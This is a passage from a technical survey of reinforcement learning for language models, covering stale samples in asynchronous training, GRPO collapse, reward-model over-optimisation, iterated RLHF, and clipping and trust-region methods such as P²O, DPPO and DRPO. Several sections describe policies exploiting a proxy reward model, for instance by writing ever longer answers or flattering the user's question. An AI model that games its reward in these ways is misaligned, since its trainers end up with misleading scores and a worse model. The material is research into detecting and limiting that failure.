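where $g_i$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability. Responses with large weights and large gradients add the most noise, so they count most towards the baseline. When all the weights and gradients are equal in size, $b$ is simply the average reward of the batch. Each of the two changes helped by itself, and together they worked best.

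With a delay of ten updates, VCPO scored 71.6% on competition mathematics, compared with 72.0% for training without delay, and used 31% fewer GPU-hours. On a harder task that required calling outside tools, VCPO with a delay of two updates scored 27.8%, compared with 26.7% without delay, and used 60% fewer GPU-hours, partly because the model needed fewer updates. Training remained stable at a delay of 128 updates, but Huang and colleagues included that run only as a stress test because the gains in speed had already levelled off at ten.

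Lambert notes that longer gaps also make it easier to spread a run across several data centres, which then exchange weights less often. Some of the time savings don't require any delay, though. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that trains on finished responses while others are still being generated, but uses only responses from the latest weights.

### When plain GRPO collapses

Staleness counts updates, but the policy moves further in an update with a higher learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO without any extra correction for old samples. Both sizes gave the results below, where each number is the update at which the reward collapsed:

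| Updates between renewals | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run in which the interval multiplied by the learning rate was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less stayed stable, and every run in which it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. The runs used AdamW, which rescales gradients so that the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate. The product therefore approximates how far the policy can move from the sampling model before that model is next renewed.

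This reduces the benefit of longer intervals for plain GRPO. Doubling the interval requires halving the learning rate, so the policy can move no further between renewals than before. If learning depends mainly on the total distance the policy moves, the run needs as many renewals as before and twice as many updates.

Among the runs that failed, the time of collapse depended on the learning rate alone. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was always $3.2\times10^{-5}$. The match is less exact than it appears, because Song and colleagues could record a collapse only at a renewal. With an interval of 32, a run that failed after 10 updates would be recorded as failing after 32. Qwen3-8B, which they tested only at an interval of 16, followed the same pattern with a product twice as large.

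A developer can easily mistake a slow collapse for stability, because at the lowest learning rate in the table, the unstable run could improve for hundreds of updates before it failed. Song and colleagues also found that successive gradients became more similar before a collapse, but this warning came late close to the boundary. Lowering the learning rate slightly further, to $8\times10^{-8}$, kept the 3-billion-parameter model stable for about 1,400 updates at the same interval of 32.

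### A loss designed for old samples

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, dispute that delay has to hurt. They argue that the trouble comes from forcing old samples into a method designed for fresh ones. Their method, OAPL, takes the sampling model as the reference in the KL-penalised objective. The best policy then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{samp}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x),$$

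where $V(x)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the sampling model's responses. OAPL estimates $V$ from a group of responses to the same prompt and trains the policy to minimise the squared difference between the two sides.

Suppose two of four sampled answers are correct, with reward 1, and two are wrong, with reward 0. With $\beta = 1$, $V$ is $\log\big((2e + 2)/4\big) = 0.62$. The target for the log-ratio is 0.38 for a correct answer and −0.62 for a wrong one, the same implicit rewards as in the earlier DPO example with two responses. The log-ratio compares the policy with the model that generated the samples, so the targets stay valid however many updates the policy has had since. The loss needs no importance weights, which could grow out of control.

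On competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, OAPL renewed its samples every 50 updates and outperformed GRPO trained on samples at most one update old. It also learned steadily when it renewed them every 100 updates. For programming, Ritter and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two rounds, with about 400 updates in the first. This model matched DeepCoder, which others had trained from the same starting point with GRPO, after generating about 200,000 responses instead of 650,000. However, DeepCoder scored lower in these tests than the 60.6% its developers had published, which Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce.

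These comparisons change both the loss and the delay. They show that a method can do well with old samples, but not whether OAPL would do better with fresh ones.

Comparing the experiments also suggests that how much delay training can tolerate depends largely on the loss. OAPL's learning rate on mathematics was $10^{-6}$, so at an interval of 100 the product of learning rate and interval was $10^{-4}$, about 30 times the level at which plain GRPO collapsed. Semi-online DPO at $s = 100$ had the same product and matched online training. This is far from a controlled test, because the models were different and Lanchantin and colleagues had adjusted their optimiser for stability in a way that shrinks small updates. But both losses have an optimum that does not change as the samples age, which is probably also why online DPO tolerated old samples in the summarisation experiments.

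### Learned preferences and checkable answers

The results for GRPO, VCPO and OAPL all come from tasks whose answers a program can check. The evidence on learned preference rewards covers shorter delays and comes from the shuffling test, the summarisation and chatbot experiments in *Asynchronous RLHF*, and the instruction-following half of the semi-online experiments, where the longest successful interval was 10. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) also tests its asynchronous method, which uses another loss meant for off-policy data, on preference tuning, among other tasks.

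Preference training should tolerate delay better than training on worked solutions in one respect: chat replies are usually much shorter, so their importance weights multiply fewer ratios. If the policies diverge by 0.001 nats per token, the effective sample size is about 14% of the batch for 1,000-token answers and 55% for 300-token ones.

OAPL's approach may carry over less well to learned rewards. It resets its reference at every renewal and has no penalty for leaving the original model. Ritter and colleagues want this because their only goal is to raise the reward, and a correct answer stays correct however far the policy moves. With a learned reward, the same design would compound the reward model's errors from one interval to the next, as iterative DPO with a moving reference does.

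A learned reward also makes failure harder to notice. When GRPO collapses on mathematics, the developer can see the reward fall. In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, answers kept getting longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer answers, whether the samples were fresh or slightly old. Online DPO on those prompts also cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Effective sample size would not have revealed either problem, because it compares the policy only with the model that generated its latest samples.

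## Whether fresh samples move the shift into the reward model

The growing length of answers in the instruction-following runs just described illustrates a general objection to on-policy sampling. New responses match the policy but not the reward model's training data, so the error moves from the policy update to the reward model's scores.

In the earlier example, a policy starts to praise the user's question. No labeller has compared such answers with others, so the reward model's score for praise is an extrapolation. If that score is high, training on each fresh batch strengthens the habit instead of removing it.

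Iterative DPO has the same weakness when a fixed reward model labels every round. Dong and colleagues used one reward model to label all three rounds, so the pairs in the third round were new to the policy but further than earlier pairs from the reward model's training data. Iterative DPO avoids this weakness only if people, or a judge trained on newer labels, compare the responses in each round. Offline DPO collects no judgements on new text, so the policy can't mislead a judge, but there is also no warning when the policy starts to write something that nobody has judged, such as the advice to put ice on a burn.

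### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure carefully what happens when a policy trains for too long against a fixed reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to raise the proxy's score. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

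Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is not the KL weight). The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the formula gives:

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
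| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

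One of their examples shows the failure on a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred samples, the proxy picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are noisier than the averages, and with 30,000 samples the proxy picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored higher than "A sponge".

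Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, a response that scores 2 above the mean is 1 above the mean in quality, and one that scores 4 above is 2 above in quality. The noise halves the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to distribution shift. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer answers are better, which stops being true for the very long answers that the policy comes to write. They inferred this cause from the shape of the curve and did not test it separately.

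Offline methods also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and similar losses, which train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the over-optimisation. Tang and colleagues' offline runs over-optimised too. DPO is still vulnerable without a separate reward model because its implicit reward also extrapolates from old preference pairs.

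### The falling accuracy of the judge

Tang and colleagues tested the proxy preference model more directly by measuring how often it agreed with the golden preference model on pairs the policy generated at each stage of an online run. The proxy's accuracy declined over the run, as the policy moved away from the pairs the proxy had trained on.

This fits the explanation that Gao and colleagues gave, but unfamiliar text may not be the only cause. As a policy settles on one way of answering, its two responses to a prompt may become more alike, which would make them harder for any judge to rank. Comparing pairs from early and late in training with equal gaps in gold score would separate the two causes.

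A judge does not have to get worse as the policy changes, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on tasks with an answer key, so the reward could be checked against the correct answers for all 25,600 responses the policy generated in a run. The reward was a probability that the answer was correct. Its average calibration error, the gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right, was 0.074 on these responses, compared with 0.141 for a more common way of reading scores from the same underlying model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Checking an answer against a key is a narrower task than judging whether people would prefer it, so a judge of tact or helpfulness may be less reliable.

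### Reweighting the old labels

One reply to the objection is to correct the reward model for the shift without collecting anything new. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the point that more labels of the old kind can only help so much. Suppose replies improve up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If most labelled replies have fewer than 200 words, the best fit rewards length, however many such labels there are. Once the policy writes 300 words, the best fit for its replies would penalise length. A reward model flexible enough to represent the true preferences exactly would not have this problem with unlimited labels, but real reward models fall short of that.

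Their method, OCRM, makes the old pairs count as if the current policy had written them:

1. Train the reward model on pairs from the supervised fine-tuned model, $\pi^1$, in the usual way.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples, giving $\pi^2$.
3. Give each stored pair the weight that Nguyen and colleagues used for DPO, which is the product of its two responses' probability ratios, here between $\pi^2$ and $\pi^1$.
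4. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs and labels, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
5. Make $\pi^2$ the reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value model and optimiser, and continue training the policy against the new reward model.

The labels need no separate weights, because a labeller's preference between two texts does not depend on which model wrote them. In the example, the few stored replies of around 300 words would gain enough weight for the reward model to learn to penalise length. As with DPO, a few samples can dominate the weighted average. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so raising the weight limit tenfold requires about a hundred times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

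They tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model supplying the labels for about 278,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries. A stage is one pass through reward modelling and policy training:

| Policy | Fixed reward model | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
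| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |

The largest model used GRPO and the others PPO. Only the Pythia 1B results average several runs, and the low baseline for Pythia 2.8B may come from an unlucky run. The gains were smaller on chat prompts, at three or four points. OCRM needed no new labels and added 19% to the training time of the 1-billion-parameter model.

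The weights probably account for little of these large gains. Raw weights would have been too noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues capped them at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001. A pair that had become $e^{50}$ times less likely still had a weight of 0.95, and no pair could have a weight above 1.003. The retrained reward model therefore minimised almost the same loss as the original. They also tried powers up to 0.03, where the weights differ considerably, but the win rate after two stages varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend.

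An ablation suggests that most of the gain comes from moving the KL reference instead. In a single run with Pythia 1B, PPO scored 59.6%, and resetting the value model and optimiser raised this to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without any correction to the reward model. Simply weakening the KL penalty did not match the full method. The remaining four points could come from retraining the reward model rather than correcting it. Two reward models trained on the same pairs can make different mistakes, so switching between them may stop the policy from exploiting the first one's. The experiment did not test this by including a reward model retrained with equal weights.

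The principle is sounder than this test suggests. In a small two-dimensional task with unflattened weights, the reweighted reward model became more accurate around the current policy, and training continued to improve where ordinary PPO stalled. In language, a policy has far more room to move into regions that no stored pair covers, where reweighting cannot help.

Other methods give the reward model new text but no new human judgements. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that fixed reward models worsen the shift. In its method, the policy samples a group of responses at every step, and the reward model trains on them by self-supervision before scoring them. Ackermann and colleagues tested an older design, RLP-SPG, which samples ten responses, groups those that mean the same, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from outside it. On summaries it did worse than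 ordinary PPO, with 57.1% against 62.9% for Pythia 1B. Once a policy has learned a flaw that most of its responses share, agreement among them is a poor guide to quality.

### Collecting new labels each round

The second reply is to have labellers compare the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model on the results. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and each new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ around its own starting policy, the final gold score is

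$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

With the values in the table above, the predicted score is 0.79 after one round that goes 100 nats from the initial policy. Covering the same total distance $d$ in two rounds gives 3.56, and in four rounds 6.33. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that distances $d$ add up across rounds, and it can't hold for very many rounds because the predicted score would grow without limit.

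Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the approach over four rounds. In each one, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and a new reward model trained on them. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million, with some runs at 160 million. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty, so that over-optimisation had every chance to appear. Most settings had eight repetitions. The experiments varied what each round kept from earlier ones:

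| Kept from earlier rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | All pairs, the newest 1,000, or 1,000 drawn from all rounds | Keeping all pairs was best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | The newest, the mean or lowest score of all, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and lowest scores came close to keeping all pairs |
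| Policy | Restart from the fine-tuned model, continue from the last policy, or start between the two | Restarting was the most reliable |

After one round, the gold score fell below zero when the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, all three ways of combining pairs kept the score positive at such distances if the policy restarted each round. Gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

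Keeping all the pairs raises their number from 1,000 to 4,000 by the last round, so training each reward model on only the newest 1,000 pairs is a better test of freshness. That version avoided the collapse with no more labels than the first round had. Labels on the trained policy's responses were therefore more useful than the same number on the original model's responses. Wolf and colleagues did not test whether 4,000 labels on the original model's responses would have done as well as 4,000 spread over the rounds.

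Continuing from the last policy worked badly. It over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then the policy's answers had lost much of their variety, so later reward models had little to select from. This design is the closest to the one Gao and colleagues' formula describes, but the formula's benefit comes from short rounds that end before the score falls, and these rounds ran far past that point. Starting from a point between the old policy and the new one gave steady improvement but could not recover badly over-optimised runs. The moving starting point made the reward model's errors hard to undo, as the moving reference did with label errors in iterative DPO.

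### When new labels are worth more than new samples

A fixed reward model can score any number of new samples, but those scores add no information about what people prefer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how far a given set of labels can take a policy. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ nats, the average gain in reward is at most

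$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of labelled responses that are relevant to a new prompt. The reason is simple: $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the labels can do no better than pick out the best of those. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further gains nothing. In the most favourable case, $p = 1$, the limits are:

| Comparisons | Useful KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain, in units of $\sigma$ |
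|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4 |

The theory predicts that a thousand times as many labels would raise the ceiling by only 38%. To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best gold score grew with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. Best-of-$n$ selection went no further than about 8 nats, well short of many RLHF runs, and the theory does not account for how a real reward model generalises between similar responses.

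Their result also assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowing anything about the rewards, and all the responses in their experiments came from one fixed model. The slow growth therefore applies to labelling more pairs of the same kind. Iterated labelling avoids it by using earlier labels to choose new responses.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. A simulated labeller built on Gemini 1.5 Pro compared responses from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy did as well as one trained with a reward model fitted to 200,000 labels on the initial model's responses. The method also chose pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, and gave every sampled response a small positive push, which prevented a collapse seen in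 earlier online runs. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes from the whole design, not from fresh labels alone. It also corresponds to a more modest difference in quality, since in the formula above, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels on the initial model's responses raises the ceiling by only 10%.

New labels are especially valuable when there are very few. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Sampling more responses for such a weak reward model to score would be wasteful.

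New human labels become a better use of the budget than new samples once the policy has moved beyond the responses that the reward model can rank. Until then, the existing reward model can still score new samples correctly. Developers can check whether it still does by having people label a few hundred pairs of responses from the current policy and measuring how often the reward model agrees. With 400 pairs and 70% agreement, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. The labels can then be used to train the next reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes a similar step in every iteration of training a model to write critiques. Each iteration first updates the judge of those critiques on examples with human feedback, then uses the updated judge to score the rest.

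## Whether limiting updates can replace new samples

New samples and labels become less useful as the policy changes, so developers who rely on them have to keep collecting more. P²O is meant for developers who have only a fixed set of preference pairs. Its clipping may let a policy train on the same pairs several times without becoming unstable, but the policy may still not learn from them what it would have learned from new samples.

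### The P²O experiments

Liu and colleagues compared P²O and its companion PKTO with DPO, IPO and KTO on GPT-2 (125 million parameters), GPT-2-medium (355 million) and Llama-3.2 (1 billion). For each of three preference datasets, they trained on 400 pairs for two passes and tested on another 100. Accuracy was the share of test pairs in which the preferred response had the higher implicit reward:

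| Model | Dataset | DPO | IPO | KTO | P²O | PKTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anthropic dialogues | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 | UltraFeedback | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | Orca | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2-medium | Anthropic dialogues | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2-medium | UltraFeedback | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
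| GPT-2-medium | Orca | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2 | Anthropic dialogues | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2 | UltraFeedback | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2 | Orca | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Liu and colleagues describe P²O and PKTO as the top two in all nine comparisons, but this doesn't match their results. On Orca, P²O came fourth of five with both larger models, scoring 0.63 to DPO's 0.77 with one and 0.73 to 0.80 with the other. With Llama on UltraFeedback, all five methods did worse than chance.

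With 100 test pairs and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points. Most of the gaps between P²O and DPO are therefore too small to interpret, and the largest, 14 points, favours DPO. On average, P²O leads DPO by 0.7 points. The evidence for PKTO is stronger, since it matched or beat DPO every time and led by 3.7 points on average.

A separate test on Anthropic's dialogues with GPT-2 measured how far each method moved the policy from the reference model:

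| Method | Accuracy | Average margin | KL divergence per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.560 | 0.329 | 1.125 |
| IPO | 0.487 | −0.071 | 0.865 |
| KTO | 0.527 | 0.396 | 2.764 |
| P²O | 0.547 | 0.459 | 0.871 |
| PKTO | 0.593 | 0.343 | 0.409 |

P²O diverged less than DPO but was slightly less accurate, while PKTO had the lowest divergence and the highest accuracy. IPO has no clipping and diverged about as much as P²O, so lower divergence alone is not evidence that clipping works. The accuracies also differ from those in the first table for the same model and dataset, with P²O at 0.547 instead of 0.62. All five accuracies here are multiples of 1/150, so they can't come from a single test on 100 pairs.

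Even the lowest of these divergences is large. At the same rate per token, a 100-token reply would be about 41 nats from the reference model under PKTO and 87 under P²O. The Anthropic PPO experiments mentioned earlier passed 25 nats over a whole response. None of the tests evaluated the trained models' own text, and how accurately a policy ranks stored pairs is a poor guide to the quality of the answers it writes.

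### What the clipping prevents

With the full P²O method, Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.56 and a KL divergence of 0.79 nats per token. When they removed the clipping, accuracy fell to about 0.48 and the divergence rose to about 61. When they removed the KL penalty instead, accuracy was 0.59 and the divergence was 0.92. They attribute the stability of training to clipping.

But unclipped P²O differs from DPO, which also has no clipping and reached only 1.125. The unclipped loss still multiplies each implicit reward by the probability ratio, which makes updates much stronger. Suppose $\beta = 0.2$, as in the experiments, and the snapshot is the reference model. After a few steps, the preferred response has become 2.7 times as likely and the rejected one has not changed. DPO would push up the log-probability of the preferred response with a strength of 0.09, and unclipped P²O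 with a strength of 0.40. Clipping reduces the latter to 0.10, so in this case it removes an instability that P²O itself introduced.

Much of the remaining difference from DPO may come from the KL penalty. When Liu and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 0.1, the divergence fell from about 1.0 to 0.3 and accuracy hardly changed. Developers could add the same penalty to DPO, but the experiments did not include that comparison.

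The limit on reuse was also lower than the theory suggests. Accuracy rose from 0.51 with one step per mini-batch to 0.56 with three, a gain about the size of the standard error. With five steps, training collapsed and the divergence passed 60 nats per token, although the theory puts the best number of steps at about 6.7. *QUATRO* (2026) describes a similar failure in methods that clip ratios, where more samples leave the clipping range as updates on them accumulate, and clipping no longer controls how far the policy moves on those samples.

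### What a limit on stored responses can guarantee

As described earlier, P²O limits the ratios only of stored responses, so it can't guarantee a small KL divergence from the snapshot. This is less of a problem in PPO because the snapshot wrote the samples. The share of probability that has moved between the snapshot and the current policy, known as the total variation distance, is then

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}, \pi_\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(y) - 1|\,\big],$$

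so the ratios in a batch provide an estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved.

Ratios of stored responses from another source do not provide such an estimate, even with a smaller $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues list shift beyond the fixed training set among the problems their methods do not address.

The proof of P²O's guarantee also assumes that a limit on each token's ratio gives the same limit for the whole response. But if each token in a 200-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, the response's ratio is $1.001^{200} \approx 1.22$, which exceeds P²O's limit of 1.15. A limit on the whole response's ratio can also allow large changes to individual tokens, because if one token becomes ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the response's ratio is still 1.

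Adjusting for length does not solve the problem by itself. In early runs of *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), limiting the geometric mean of the token ratios to between 0.999 and 1.001 rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. The final method instead computes a lower bound on the KL divergence at each token and limits the average of these bounds over the response.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPO's limits on individual tokens also give weak guarantees for long responses. PPO's objective only approximates the change in average reward. If $T$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token, the classical bound on the approximation error is $T(T-1)\delta$. With 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats, the bound is 1,677, even though the reward lies between 0 and 1. For a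 200-token chat reply with the same divergence, it is about 4. The paper's tighter bounds reduce 1,677 to 8.2, or 4.1 with an extra measurement, which is still too large to guarantee any improvement at that length.

If the policy has moved too far on a token, ignoring that token's update doesn't move it back, so Li and colleagues discard the whole response if any of its tokens exceeds the limit. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a change to an early token affects everything written after it. Its method keeps a running total of the divergence across the response and tightens the limit as that total grows.

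### Rare and common tokens

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object to using the ratio at all. They compare changes to a rare token and a common one under a typical clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Probability moved | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | No |
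| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Yes |

The common token's probability changes 19 times as much as the rare token's, but only the rare token's change exceeds the limit. PPO therefore slows learning about rare tokens while allowing large changes to common ones. In one experiment, removing clipping for tokens with probability below 0.1 made training noticeably faster.

DPPO discards an update only if it would move a token's probability further from the sampling model's and the divergence between the sampling model and the model being trained already exceeds a threshold. In its simplest form, the divergence is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, and a typical threshold is 0.15. On a set of mathematics problems that the initial model could already solve, methods with no limit on updates collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO reached a nearly perfect reward.

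A small fraction of updates caused most of the instability in one method. Qi and colleagues stabilised its training by blocking updates on wrong answers only where a token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. This blocked at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not stabilise training.

They also found that the limit has to measure distance from the model that generated the samples. When they measured it from the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead, a previously stable version of DPPO collapsed, even though these differed from the sampling probabilities only because of the mismatch between inference engine and trainer described earlier. P²O measures distance from a snapshot that may be unrelated to the model that generated the stored pairs. Its loss is different, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is reason to doubt that the snapshot is a good substitute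 for that model.

DPPO also raised a learned reward faster than GRPO and to a higher level on two chat models, and one of the models scored 80.9% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0. Faster progress on a learned reward can bring over-optimisation sooner, because DPPO's limit on updates does not keep the policy near the reward model's training data.

### Pulling the policy back

A reply to DPPO points out that ignoring an update leaves the policy wherever it has drifted. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the cut-off with a smooth penalty. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's update by

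$$1 - s\,\frac{|\pi_\theta(y_t) - \pi_{\mathrm{samp}}(y_t)|}{\delta},$$

where $s$ is 1 if the update would move the token further from the sampling model and −1 if it would bring it back. Suppose $\delta = 0.15$ and the sampling model gave a useful token a probability of 0.50. The update has a third of its normal strength once the probability reaches 0.60, and no effect at 0.65. At 0.70 the multiplier is −0.33, so the update lowers the probability again.

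In six settings, all on mathematics, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods. Training without any limit sometimes did well, but in three settings accuracy fell, in one case from 25% to 17%. A version of DRPO that applied the penalty only beyond DPPO's limit did about as well as the full method, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from pulling the policy back. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) refines how such methods identify harmful updates. Changing one token's probability changes the probabilities of the others, so the sampled token alone does not show whether an update increases the divergence.

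All these methods still learn from recent samples, and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) gives a reason they need to. The study compared GRPO's updates on older and fresh samples. Without clipping, the update on older samples was about 200 times as large. Clipping made the two almost equal in size, but their directions still differed by 47.4 degrees.

Fresh samples can't replace a limit on updates either. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a GRPO run with only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The run improved at first, then drifted far from the reference model and collapsed. The software mismatch may have contributed, because single-update training in the VeXact experiments stayed stable once the mismatch was gone.

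### Proximal updates on data from another source

Using data from another source can also change the policy that a proximal method is aiming for, even with unlimited data. Qiang Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, considers updates that maximise an average advantage, weighted by the probability ratio, minus a penalty for moving away from an anchor model $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. If the data come from a different distribution $\mu$ and the penalty is a KL penalty, the best policy is

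$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[A(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the anchor model generated the data, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 and $\lambda$ lowers every response by the same factor. Otherwise, responses that are rare in the data lose more. This holds when $\lambda$ is positive, as it usually is when advantages average zero under the anchor model.

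Suppose the anchor model gives three answers about a burn equal probability. Running water and a wet cloth are equally good, with an advantage of 0.5, and butter has an advantage of −1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy depends on the data as follows:

| Answer | Data from the anchor model: share | Resulting probability | Data from elsewhere: share | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running water | 33% | 45% | 60% | 52% |
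| Wet cloth | 33% | 45% | 10% | 38% |
| Butter | 33% | 10% | 30% | 11% |

The policy now prefers running water only because it appears more often in the data. Qiang Liu removes this bias by learning an extra number per prompt to rescale the ratios. The rescaling provides no information about answers missing from the data. The formula applies to PPO-style objectives but not to DPO, whose optimum does not depend on where the pairs came from, provided the pairs cover the target well.

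### Why the KL penalty may be too weak

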